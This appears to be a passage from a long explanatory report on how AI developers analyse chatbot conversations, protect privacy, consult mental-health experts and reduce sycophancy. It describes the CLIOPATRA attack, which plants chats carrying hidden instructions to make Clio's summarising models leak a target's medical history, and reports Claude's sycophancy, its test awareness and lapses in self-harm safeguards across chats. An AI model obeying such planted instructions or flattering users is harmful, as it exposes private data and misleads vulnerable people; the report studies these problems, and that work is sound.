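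In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) measured the drawbacks of these protections on a small scale. Mehta planted traceable strings, such as made-up email addresses, in 3,000 invented conversations. Summaries that quoted examples leaked a string in 50 of the 52 groups that contained one. Setting a minimum group size of 25 and automatically removing identifiers stopped every measured leak but cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The missing groups held only about 7% of the planted strings, which suggests that the remaining groups still covered most conversations but fewer topics. Mehta tested the two protections only together, so the result doesn't show how much the minimum size contributed.

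Anthropic largely gives up this protection for its own safety work. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that it runs a different version of Clio whose results staff can link to individual accounts. According to Tamkin and colleagues, this version also skips the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and only a small number of authorised staff can see the results. They used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, even though no single conversation broke the rules.

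Researchers also compared Clio's groups with the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group that Clio titled "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes", and they wrongly flagged questions about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Reviewers who read only flagged conversations don't see the ones the classifiers miss. Clio partly solves this problem because it can reveal a whole category of missed conversations, provided the category is common enough to form a group.

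### A guarantee that doesn't depend on a model's judgment

Clio's privacy depends on several language models following their instructions. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that holds even if they don't. Suppose the same analysis is run twice, once with Marta's conversation and once without it. If a reader of the published results can hardly tell which run produced them, the results can't reveal much about her conversation.

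Exact counts fail this test. Someone who knows about 40 other conversations in a group and sees a count of 41 has learned that there is one more. If the analyst adds random noise before publishing, the count might come out as 33 or 52, and the difference of one no longer means anything. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. For any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible results E, an analysis M must satisfy:

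Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases that exceed the main limit. If ε is 0.04 and δ is zero, e^ε is about 1.04, so including Marta's conversation can make any result at most about 4% more likely. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7. If ε is 25, the factor is about 72 billion, so the guarantee provides almost no protection.

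*SHIP* (2026), a paper on a newer system, treats Google Research's Urania as a differentially private version of Clio. Like Clio, Urania summarises conversations and turns the summaries into embeddings. Its clustering method adds noise and releases only the centres of the groups. Urania then adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups whose noisy size is below a threshold. For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of conversations and picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a list fixed in advance, typically of about 200 words. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. The model that writes the final description receives only these keywords, not the conversations or their summaries. The total ε for the analysis is the sum of the ε values of the three noisy steps.

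With this method, Marta's conversation might add "family", "message" and "conflict" to a noisy count. Even if she had typed her full address, it couldn't appear in the description.

Like a minimum group size, the guarantee hides rare problems, and here the mathematics makes that unavoidable. If a result barely changes when one conversation is removed, nobody can use it to detect a problem that occurred in only one conversation. At ε = 0.1, a common way of adding noise typically shifts a count by about 14. That hardly matters for a group of 5,000, but it is more than the entire count for a group of 12. The fixed keyword list is another limit, because it may not yet include a word for a new kind of harm. Liu and colleagues offer ways to build the list from the conversations themselves, but these keep a word only if enough conversations share it.

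Google has since used Urania on real traffic. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini, Google's chatbot, to make or edit images. They sorted the conversations into roughly 800 groups with a total ε of at most 0.04, and dropped groups of fewer than 50 as an extra precaution. The researchers weren't looking for rare harms, but their work is good evidence that a strong privacy guarantee is workable at scale for popular uses, such as viral trends and product pictures.

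The guarantee also covers only a single conversation, and Marta has had dozens. If 30 of hers were in the data, the effective ε for her as a person could be 30 × 0.04 = 1.2, which would raise the factor from 1.04 to about 3.3. Someone who writes every night therefore gets the weakest protection, despite having the most privacy at stake.

### An attack on Clio

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes how an outsider might extract one person's secret from a system like Clio. The attacker knows a user's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn the diagnosis. He writes chats that mention those details so that Clio will group them with the target's conversation. The chats also contain hidden instructions for the first model to pass the text on unchanged and for the summarising model to include the patient's medical history. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker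 submits 49 copies. Clio publishes a description if the target's conversation brings the group to 50, and drops the group if it doesn't. The minimum is meant to protect privacy, but here it lets the attacker confirm that the group includes the target's conversation.

The researchers attacked a local copy of Anthropic's system, built from the published prompts, rather than the live system. They added 100 invented medical conversations to 1,000 real ones from WildChat. In one version of the attack, the attacker names a disease only when the description reveals it. When small and large Qwen models ran the copy, the attacker named a disease for 65% of targets and was right 98% of the time. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had written the prompts, the attacker named one for 17% of targets and was always right. The attack succeeded less often on larger samples. With 100,000 conversations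 and Claude models, the attacker named a disease for only 2% of targets, all correctly, despite knowing five symptoms.

Clio's automated privacy check rejected none of the 163 group descriptions from which Annamalai and colleagues had extracted the disease. More than half got the top score, often because they contained no name or address. The 98% accuracy figure couldn't have revealed this weakness.

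Anthropic acknowledged the risk when Annamalai and colleagues reported it, and told them it was exploring better filters and tighter access, but it doubts whether the attack is practical. In its appendix, it argues that an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing the research question or the dates of the sample, and that enough of them would have to be randomly sampled and then get past human review. It also commissioned an audit, in which privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results. They couldn't, although they did link one group to a popular open-source software project.

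Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or someone close to one, could know a study's design in advance. Anthropic's appendix covers planted conversations and malicious researchers, but as separate threats. The audit couldn't settle the question either, because this attack has to begin before the sample is drawn, and the specialists received finished results.

Random sampling is Anthropic's best defence. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would need to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would still have only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being included, which the attacker can't improve. Someone who wants Marta's secrets in particular will probably fail, but an attacker who would accept anyone's has a better chance. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, mainly because of the software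 project that the auditors identified. Attackers would then need to plant more chats, but the larger minimums would also hide more of the rare harms.

Urania resisted the attack better, even at settings far too weak for real use. With Claude models, the attacker's answers were right 48% of the time at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% against Clio. Kairouz helped to write both *Urania* and *CLIOPATRA*, so this isn't a wholly independent comparison, but the paper does report Urania's drawbacks. By several measures, including how many topics they cover, its results are substantially worse than those of a system without the guarantee. That is a serious loss for a developer looking for unfamiliar problems.

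### Studies of emotional use and disempowerment

Developers can also use models to check every conversation for a particular problem and count how often it occurs. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did this for emotional use of ChatGPT in 2025 and ran a controlled trial alongside it. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for emotional cues, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, so an average over all users would reveal little about the people most affected.

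Fang, Liu and colleagues reported the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks in one of nine ways. Each combined a format (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice). Questionnaires measured participants' loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

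Random assignment lets researchers conclude that a kind of conversation caused a difference, because the groups differed only by chance at the start. Compared with conversations on any subject, personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence. This would be hard to guess from transcripts, since someone who reads a conversation full of confidences would probably expect it to increase dependence.

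People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people, whatever group they were in. But participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. The trial also can't show how participants would have fared without a chatbot, since everyone in it had one.

Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (2026) covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the user would come to believe something false, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000,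 or one in 1,300, with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Software development made up about 40% of use and carried little risk, so rates in personal matters were well above average.

These numbers depend on a model's judgment of emotion and conduct, so Clio's accuracy on topics doesn't show that they are accurate. User ratings are also a poor check, since people rated conversations with more disempowerment potential higher. That fits the earlier worry about relying on the thumbs-up button to find bad replies.

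The researchers also separated potential from "actualised" disempowerment, where the conversation itself contains signs that the harm took place. For example, a user might return to say that they sent the message Claude wrote and now regret it. Actualised harm was less common. Some of that difference must be real, since many people ignore bad advice, but people who follow it and never mention it again count as unharmed.

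### What happens after the last message

Transcripts are good evidence of how often a subject comes up and how the model responded. If Claude told a user that it would always be there for her, the words are in the log, and a developer can count how many other users got the same promise.

The log ends when Marta closes the app, so it doesn't show whether she sends the message to Ana or deletes it. If she stops writing to Claude the following week, Ana may have rung her, she may have moved to another company's chatbot, or she may be in hospital. The log would look the same in all three cases, so a developer that counted her silence as a success would sometimes be badly wrong.

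The conversation also leaves out the rest of her life, except for what she chooses to mention. She may have dinner with colleagues four times a week and write that nobody understands her only on the nights when she is alone. If Claude had a supervisor, the supervisor would ask about this. An analyst could find 10,000 similar conversations from lonely people who write at night and still not know whom any of them had seen that day.

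Transcripts also can't show what Marta would have done without Claude. She might have called an old friend, in which case the nightly conversations are probably doing her harm, or she might have spoken to nobody, in which case they may be the best part of her day. To find out which is more common, the developer would need a comparison group, such as similar people randomly given a different version of the chatbot, and would need to ask both groups about their lives some weeks later. Even then, it would learn only the average effect on such users, and Marta might be an exception.

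## Expert councils and clinician networks, and who can make a developer act

A developer may know that thousands of lonely people write to its chatbot but not know what the chatbot should do for them. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask mental health experts for help. These experts do quite different jobs, and most can advise the company but can't make it act.

### Who advises OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has an advisory council of a few researchers and a clinician network of several hundred doctors and psychologists. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) assigns the council broad questions, such as how to define and measure wellbeing and which safeguards should come first. Members of the network work on particular answers, as the clinicians who graded GPT-5's replies did.

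More than 90 members of the network had contributed to its mental health work by early September, and OpenAI counted more than 170 by late October. In a broader account of its health work, OpenAI describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses, or about 2,700 each. At five minutes per response, each physician would have spent 225 hours reviewing, or more than five weeks of full-time work. Someone who has read that many responses probably knows how the model tends to respond better than any council member does, but OpenAI runs the exercise and decides what to do with the grades.

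Anthropic seems to rely more on its own staff. The Verge reported in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* that Andrea Vallone had joined Anthropic's alignment team. At OpenAI, she had led research on how models should respond to emotional over-reliance and early signs of mental distress, a question she said had almost no established precedents. An employee in that position can follow a recommendation from the first meeting to the finished model, which an outside adviser usually can't, but she also depends on the company for her salary.

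Anthropic also has outside partners for suicide and self-harm. ThroughLine, which maintains a verified list of helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the helplines that the Claude app shows to users who may be at risk. It has also advised Anthropic on how Claude should respond to these users. The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) collects guidance for Anthropic from clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts.

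| Arrangement | Task | What the experts work from | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's council | Advise on products, research and policy | Briefings and meetings with OpenAI's teams | Advice only |
| OpenAI's clinician network | Write and grade answers, comment on policy | Example messages and responses | None over decisions, but their answers and grades feed into training and tests |
| Anthropic's in-house experts | Help decide which answers training should reward | Internal research and data | Whatever their managers give them |
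| ThroughLine and IASP | Supply helplines (ThroughLine) and guidance on suicide (both) | Their own clinical knowledge and Anthropic's questions | Advice only, apart from ThroughLine's upkeep of its list |

Google has an advisory body for young users, the Google Expert Advisory on Youth & Tech. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Programme on Adolescent Well-Being in the Digital Age*, the psychologist Andrew Przybylski declares that he sits on both this body and OpenAI's council. Few researchers specialise in this subject, so companies seeking independent advice may ask the same people.

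In August 2026, OpenAI also announced a partnership with the American Psychological Association, the main professional body for psychologists in the United States. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) describes joint plans to write guidance for parents, clinicians and school psychologists, and to bring teenagers and families together to discuss how young people use AI. This work may help a parent who notices that a child talks only to a chatbot. OpenAI doesn't describe any role for the association in approving products.

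### OpenAI's council

OpenAI introduced the council's members on 14 October 2025. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) gives them the job of advising the company, posing questions and helping define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. They had met in person for the first time the week before, and OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings on subjects such as how AI should behave in sensitive situations. The council's role is consultative, and OpenAI stated, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

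OpenAI's main example of the council's influence is parental controls, which let a parent link an account to a teenager's and receive an alert if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. Council members helped OpenAI decide which controls to build first and how to notify parents, and their comments shaped the tone of the alerts. The tone matters because a frightened parent who gets a badly worded alert could easily make the situation worse. But OpenAI consulted the members individually, and began before the council formally existed. It also seems to have asked them how to build the controls and in what order, not whether to build them.

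Later examples are less specific. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI credits the council and the clinician network with help on Trusted Contact, a feature that can alert someone the user has chosen. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) mentions "guidance from experts" but not the council, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI consulted it.

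Ars Technica pointed out that the council has no suicide prevention expert (*OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*). Two months earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to their son's suicide (The Tech Portal, *OpenAI forms 'Expert Council' on AI well-being as it prepares to ease*, 2025). The clinician network partly fills this gap in expertise, since OpenAI lists crisis intervention among its fields. However, OpenAI has the clinicians work on model behaviour, policies and testing, and the council on its broader approach to wellbeing.

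Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* named all eight members when the council started. By June 2026, OpenAI's announcement listed six. The missing members are Przybylski and Sara Johansen, who founded Stanford's Digital Mental Health Clinic. OpenAI left the original date on the announcement and added no note about the change.

The dates of their departures are therefore uncertain. The Oxford Internet Institute still listed Przybylski as a council member on a page that included news from 18 December 2025, though such profiles often go out of date. In August 2026, a Dr Sara Johansen spoke for OpenAI as its head of mental health and well-being product policy. The name and field match, so she is probably the former council member, but OpenAI didn't mention the council or say when she joined the company. This evidence doesn't show why either left the council.

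### The adult mode case

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December. He reasoned that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people, so OpenAI had first needed to learn how to protect users in fragile states. He thought that with better tools for this, adults who weren't at serious risk should have a great deal of freedom. His argument depends on OpenAI being able to tell which users are at serious risk, which is hard when dependence develops slowly.

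Altman's post surprised his employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, so he probably had not asked the council either. The council had first met a week earlier, mostly to discuss the benefits of AI.

Most public knowledge of what happened next comes from a Wall Street Journal report that relied on unnamed sources. In January 2026, OpenAI briefed the council on its plans for "adult mode", and the members unanimously objected. They expected AI-written erotica to make some users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and thought minors would find ways to access it. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council it would go ahead despite such concerns.

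The Decoder describes the objection as a vote, but Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* mentions only a unanimous warning. Engadget's description is safer because the council has no power to make decisions, so it may have had nothing to vote on.

The objection is stronger evidence if the members didn't all start from the same view. Munmun De Choudhury, who studies technology and mental health at Georgia Tech, had told Ars Technica that a one-sided bond with a machine can be better than no connection. Przybylski, who may not still have been a member in January, has spent years arguing that the public exaggerates the harm screens do to teenagers. If people with these views opposed adult mode, OpenAI couldn't easily dismiss the objection as general dislike of technology.

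OpenAI replied publicly that adult mode would produce only text, which a spokesperson described as smut rather than pornography. It also said that its age prediction met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Neither point addresses emotional dependence, which can develop through text.

The reply on age is also weaker than it sounds. The Journal's sources said the system had at one stage classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. Most of them might never ask for erotica, and OpenAI may have improved the system since. But even an error rate of 2% would misclassify about two million minors.

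The launch had already slipped from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March, OpenAI postponed it again to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users". On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that the company had put adult mode on hold indefinitely. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), OpenAI confirmed this and reportedly wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In April, The Indian Express' *OpenAI sees executive departures amid enterprise pivot, pullback from ‘side quests’* (2026) listed adult mode among several stalled projects. The latest report, a Brazilian newspaper column, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), said in September that the project still had no launch date.

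It is tempting to conclude that the experts won. They objected in January and the company stopped in March, and the research it said it wanted was about the first of their two worries. But other people were objecting too. Business Today (2026), which also drew on the Financial Times, reported that staff were already debating whether to scrap the feature before the earlier delay. The reported reasons for stopping also differ:

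- Investors thought that the business would gain little for the risk, and heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that their criticism and resistance inside the company were decisive.
- The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) adds the advisers to the list of those who pushed back.
- Thubron (2026), in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, reports that OpenAI was refocusing on other products, and that it had given the same reason for closing its video app, Sora, a few days earlier.

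The council might have contributed indirectly. An employee who thought the feature was dangerous could have told her manager that every outside expert agreed, and an investor who heard about the "suicide coach" remark might have pictured it being read out in court. But OpenAI might also have dropped the feature without the council. Without minutes, or a decision-maker's account of what changed their mind, outsiders can't tell whether the council influenced the decision. The reports do support the conclusion that the council gave an early and apparently accurate warning, and that the warning didn't stop the project at the time.

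### For and against advice that a company can ignore

A council without power has some advantages. Its members work elsewhere, so a developer can consult a leading researcher on teenage mental health who would never take a job at the company. A company may also be more willing to show unfinished plans to people who can't block them. If the council had held a veto, OpenAI would probably have waited until adult mode was nearly finished and sent lawyers to the meeting. The members could also speak freely, and a formal ruling would be unlikely to include a warning as memorable as "sexy suicide coach."

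Early advice is also easier to act on. In January, OpenAI could still have changed or dropped the feature without taking anything away from users. After a launch, any restriction would have annoyed some users who had grown used to the product, possibly including those most attached to it.

The case against such a council is that the company chooses the members, decides what to ask them and doesn't have to publish what they say. The unanimous objection suggests that OpenAI didn't simply pick people who would agree with it. Secrecy is a bigger problem. If nobody had spoken to the Journal and OpenAI had launched adult mode in March, the public would have seen an erotic product from a company with a council of respected wellbeing experts. Many people would reasonably have assumed that the experts approved and felt reassured, even though every member opposed it.

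This kind of advice can be very useful to a company that wants to know whether it is making a mistake. It protects users much less, because it depends on the company wanting to know, so the existence of a council alone is poor evidence that a product is safe.

### Five tests of a council

The adult mode case suggests five questions to ask about any developer's council.

**Does it have access to cases?** A council that sees only slides can't ask the kind of question that revealed the counsellor's weekend emails. To judge adult mode properly, members would have needed to read some of the long romantic conversations people had already had with ChatGPT, with identifying details removed, including some the members picked themselves. OpenAI describes briefings, check-ins and meetings with its teams, but doesn't mention access to transcripts.

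**Who controls the agenda?** OpenAI's council can pose questions, which has some value. But Altman promised erotica in October, and the members' reported objection came in January, when opposing the feature also meant asking the chief executive to break a public promise. A council with more control would hear about such plans before the company announced them, and could put a subject on the agenda even if the company preferred not to discuss it.

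**Does it publish its advice?** OpenAI promised to share the results of the council's work, but the public learned about the unanimous objection from a newspaper. Full publication could make members more cautious and the company less open with them. As a reasonable compromise, the council could publish its advice after a few months, with commercial details removed and the company's reply included.

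A council member who expects to lose her seat for objecting may keep quiet. Fixed terms would help, as would a rule that the company can remove a member only for a stated reason and must announce every departure. When two names disappear from a member list without explanation, outsiders can't tell whether those members left for ordinary career reasons or because of a disagreement. There is similar uncertainty about why OpenAI dismissed a vice-president who had opposed adult mode. OpenAI says it dismissed her over alleged sex discrimination, not her opposition, but Thubron notes that she denies the allegation.

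OpenAI's council can't stop a release. In 2024, OpenAI authorized a committee of its board to delay the release of a new model over safety concerns, but adult mode was a feature, not a new model. Meta went further with its Oversight Board, whose outside members make binding decisions about whether particular posts stay on Facebook or Instagram, though they can only make recommendations on general policy. A council for a chatbot could have a limited power, such as delaying a release for two months, during which the company must answer its objections in public. Monitoring boards in clinical trials would still have more power in practice, since sponsors nearly always follow their advice to stop.

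OpenAI's council falls well short on all five tests, although its freedom to raise questions gives it some influence over the agenda. The tests also depend on each other. A veto without access to cases would be risky, because members would be guessing which products to block and might block some that help people. Publication is probably the most useful change to make first, since a company that has to reply in public has a reason to consult early and to explain why a member left.

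### Checks from outside the company

Outside checks on what a developer reports differ mainly in whether they need the developer's cooperation. Testers can open an account and observe how the model responds without the developer's help. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, does this with accounts that appear to belong to teenagers. In November 2025, it and a Stanford laboratory found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had all improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but still consistently missed signs of other mental health conditions in young people (Common Sense Media, 2025).

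Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Claude a moderate risk after tests that ended in February. Anthropic restricts its app to adults, but users state their own age, so the testers gave false ages. Claude did well within a single conversation. When a tester described symptoms of serious psychosis and refused help, it held firm and offered a way to call or text a crisis line. When another said Claude was a close friend, it explained why it couldn't be one and asked who in the tester's life could fill that role.

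The main weakness appeared when testers opened a new chat. Claude had refused to give information about harmful substances to some testers who had disclosed suicidal thoughts, but it gave it to them in the new chat, even though its memory feature can carry information between chats. Claude also sometimes warned against something dangerous and then explained how to do it. In one case, it cautioned a tester about self-harm and then described ways to hide scars. Common Sense Media advises teenagers not to use Claude for mental health or emotional support.

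These tests usefully complement the developers' own figures. A reviewer who graded only the second chat might have passed it, but the testers knew what the same person had written before. But they can't estimate how often such failures happen to real users, and the models they tested (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) are no longer the newest.

Common Sense Media has also tested OpenAI's new product for teenagers. It had rated ChatGPT a high risk in October 2025, and an unacceptable risk for mental health support three weeks later. For its assessment *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers used teenage accounts from 13 July to 17 August 2026, the day before the product launched, and began a second round a week after the launch. Testing before and after a launch can show what changed for teenagers, which a company's announcement can't. The assessment also found that teenagers still get the teen version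 if no parent has linked an account, but nobody at home gets an alert. Some of the teenagers who most need those alerts probably have parents who will never link an account.

Common Sense Media isn't wholly separate from the companies it rates. HubSpot describes an earlier partnership between it and OpenAI, which Altman said would strengthen the company's safety work. The later ratings suggest the partnership didn't make the reviewers lenient. But the reviewers have no power beyond publicity, which works only if parents read the reviews or a company fears they will.

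Developers can also pay for outside tests. In 2026, Anthropic launched a $5 million grant programme for independent evaluations of how AI affects users' wellbeing. It also offers the researchers technical help and access to its models, and they will publish their tests for any developer to use. Anthropic wants tests with long conversations, because a user in distress may not mention self-harm at the start. It also wants clinicians to check the automated graders, and researchers to penalise needless refusals as well as harmful help. In one of its examples, a user asks for diet and exercise advice, and the usual answer may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone who has mentioned an eating disorder earlier.

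Anthropic chooses whom to fund and has published guidance on what a good test looks like, so grantees may be less likely to study a problem that Anthropic hasn't thought of. But once a test is public, the company can't withdraw it if Claude does badly. Developers can also train their models to pass a public test, so researchers will need to keep some cases secret or write new ones. Applications closed on 21 September, and Anthropic planned to tell successful applicants by 5 October that they could submit full proposals, so the first tests won't be finished for some time.

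Unlike the reviewers and the grant holders, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand a company's internal records. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Character.AI's developer, but not Anthropic, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The orders are part of a study, which may or may not lead to enforcement. Such studies are slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff's report in September 2024. After a similar delay, most of the products in a chatbot study would be several generations old.

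California has gone further by requiring companies to report regularly. Its companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and publish it on their websites. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes like customer service or technical help. A general assistant like ChatGPT or Claude plausibly falls within the definition, but a company could argue otherwise.

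From 1 July 2027, operators must also report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports.

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. If a company reports 200,000 referrals one year and 400,000 the next, it may have more users in distress, a better classifier, or a worse one that shows a helpline to people who are only asking about a sad novel. The count doesn't show how many people called the helpline, or how many people in distress the classifier missed. A more informative report would include the estimated share of relevant conversations that the chatbot handled badly. OpenAI has shown that a developer can at least try to measure this.

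SB 243 also lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Lawsuits under older laws already put major pressure on OpenAI. By February 2026, a California court had combined several mental health cases against the company into a single proceeding, and OpenAI expected more. Courts, unlike an advisory council, can order a company to hand over internal documents, which might eventually show what OpenAI did with its experts' advice. But a lawsuit starts only after someone believes the chatbot has hurt them or a family member.

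## How findings are turned into changes in the model

A finding from a grader, an automated count or an outside adviser helps users only after the developer changes the model or the product around it. Changing the model usually involves a loop, and information can be lost at every step. Staff notice a pattern in past conversations, define it, and decide whether the model specification needs to change. They then build training data, test the new model before release, and measure the pattern again in real use.

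### Where the loop loses information

Suppose Dan tells Claude that his wife criticised his driving in front of friends, and asks whether she is controlling. Claude replies that one remark doesn't show much. Dan objects and lists six other things she has done, and Claude now agrees that she is controlling.

An automated count might record this as one more case of Claude giving way under pressure, though the six more examples are also evidence, and a sensible friend might have changed his mind a little too. Dan's wife may be controlling, or Dan may have left out what he said to her in the car. A human reader couldn't tell which any better than the software could, because the transcript has only Dan's side.

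The developer has to define the pattern before counting it. "Gives way when challenged" is easy to apply, but graders using it would have to mark a justified change of mind as a fault. "Gives way without good reason" is closer to what the developer wants to prevent, but graders will disagree about it more often.

A finding may not require a change to the specification. Askell and Carlsmith call the constitution the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, and Anthropic can give Claude supplementary guidelines on specific issues, such as medical advice. Both kinds of text have to be general. An instruction to be honest, for example, doesn't specify how many complaints from one spouse should be enough.

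Training data has to supply that detail through examples. If the right answer in most of them is to hold firm, the model may learn to disagree rather than to weigh evidence. Invented scenarios protect Dan's privacy, but the people in them may argue more neatly than Dan does.

Tests before release cover only the problems that somebody thought to test for, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the testing report released with the model in June, concludes that the model can largely tell tests from real use. A month earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 noted that the model tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded. In both cases Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour. If those effects grew, good test results would be weaker evidence of how a model treats users.

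The new measurement has a different weakness, because the users may have changed along with the model. If Dan dislikes the new model's answers and starts asking another company's chatbot about his marriage, the measured rate of sycophancy may fall even though nobody got better advice.

Some findings lead to product changes instead of training. Before the 2024 American election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, to find out when Claude might give outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner that sent people with election questions to sources such as TurboVote. Election details change faster than models do, so a banner was probably a better remedy than training.

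### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes one pass through most of the loop. The researchers began with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. A classifier picked out about 38,000 of these (6%) in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or how to talk to a crush.

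The researchers sorted these into nine domains. The four largest were health and wellness (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%).

Another automated grader checked for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the user wanted to hear. It flagged sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. It also helped people read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness at their request.

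Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they had the most sycophantic conversations. Relationships made up 12% of the 38,000 guidance conversations, or about 4,500, and a quarter of those, more than 1,100, were sycophantic. That is about a third of all the sycophantic conversations in the sample. Spirituality had a higher rate of sycophancy, but it would have needed nearly 8% of the guidance conversations to match that number, and it evidently had fewer.

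This is a reasonable way to help the most people, but it counts every sycophantic conversation as equally bad. Flattery about a medication dose could do more harm than flattery about a text message. The grader's definition may also suit some domains better than others. When someone says that a dream was a message from her late grandmother, it isn't obvious that frank advice requires Claude to argue with her, so some of the conversations counted in the 38% may show tact rather than sycophancy.

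The researchers then looked for what was causing sycophancy in relationship conversations. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of them, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Across all guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those with pushback and 9% of those without.

More frequent pushback explains little of why Claude is more sycophantic in conversations about relationships. Six more conversations in every hundred had pushback, and each was nine percentage points more likely to be sycophantic, which adds only about half a point to the overall rate. The actual gap is about 18 points, since the rate outside relationships works out at roughly 7%. The user's one-sided account probably matters more, perhaps because it makes pushback harder to resist. Anthropic also attributes the sycophancy to the combination of pushback and hearing only one side.

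Part of the difference between 18% and 9% may also come from the definition. One of the grader's criteria is whether Claude keeps its position when challenged, and Claude can fail that one only if somebody challenges it.

The researchers identified the kinds of pushback that tended to produce sycophantic replies, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, as Dan did. They then built synthetic relationship scenarios around these patterns for training. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution. Anthropic doesn't report changing the constitution itself.

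Anthropic tested the result with prefilled stress tests, in which a new model gets the start of a real conversation that an older model handled badly. The conversations came from users who had pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which shares the exchange with Anthropic. The new model reads the older model's replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so to do well it has to change its behavior partway through the conversation.

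In relationship conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, also did better on guidance overall. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer back and forth when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. A good supervisor does something similar, answering the question and then returning to something the person said earlier but hadn't connected with it.

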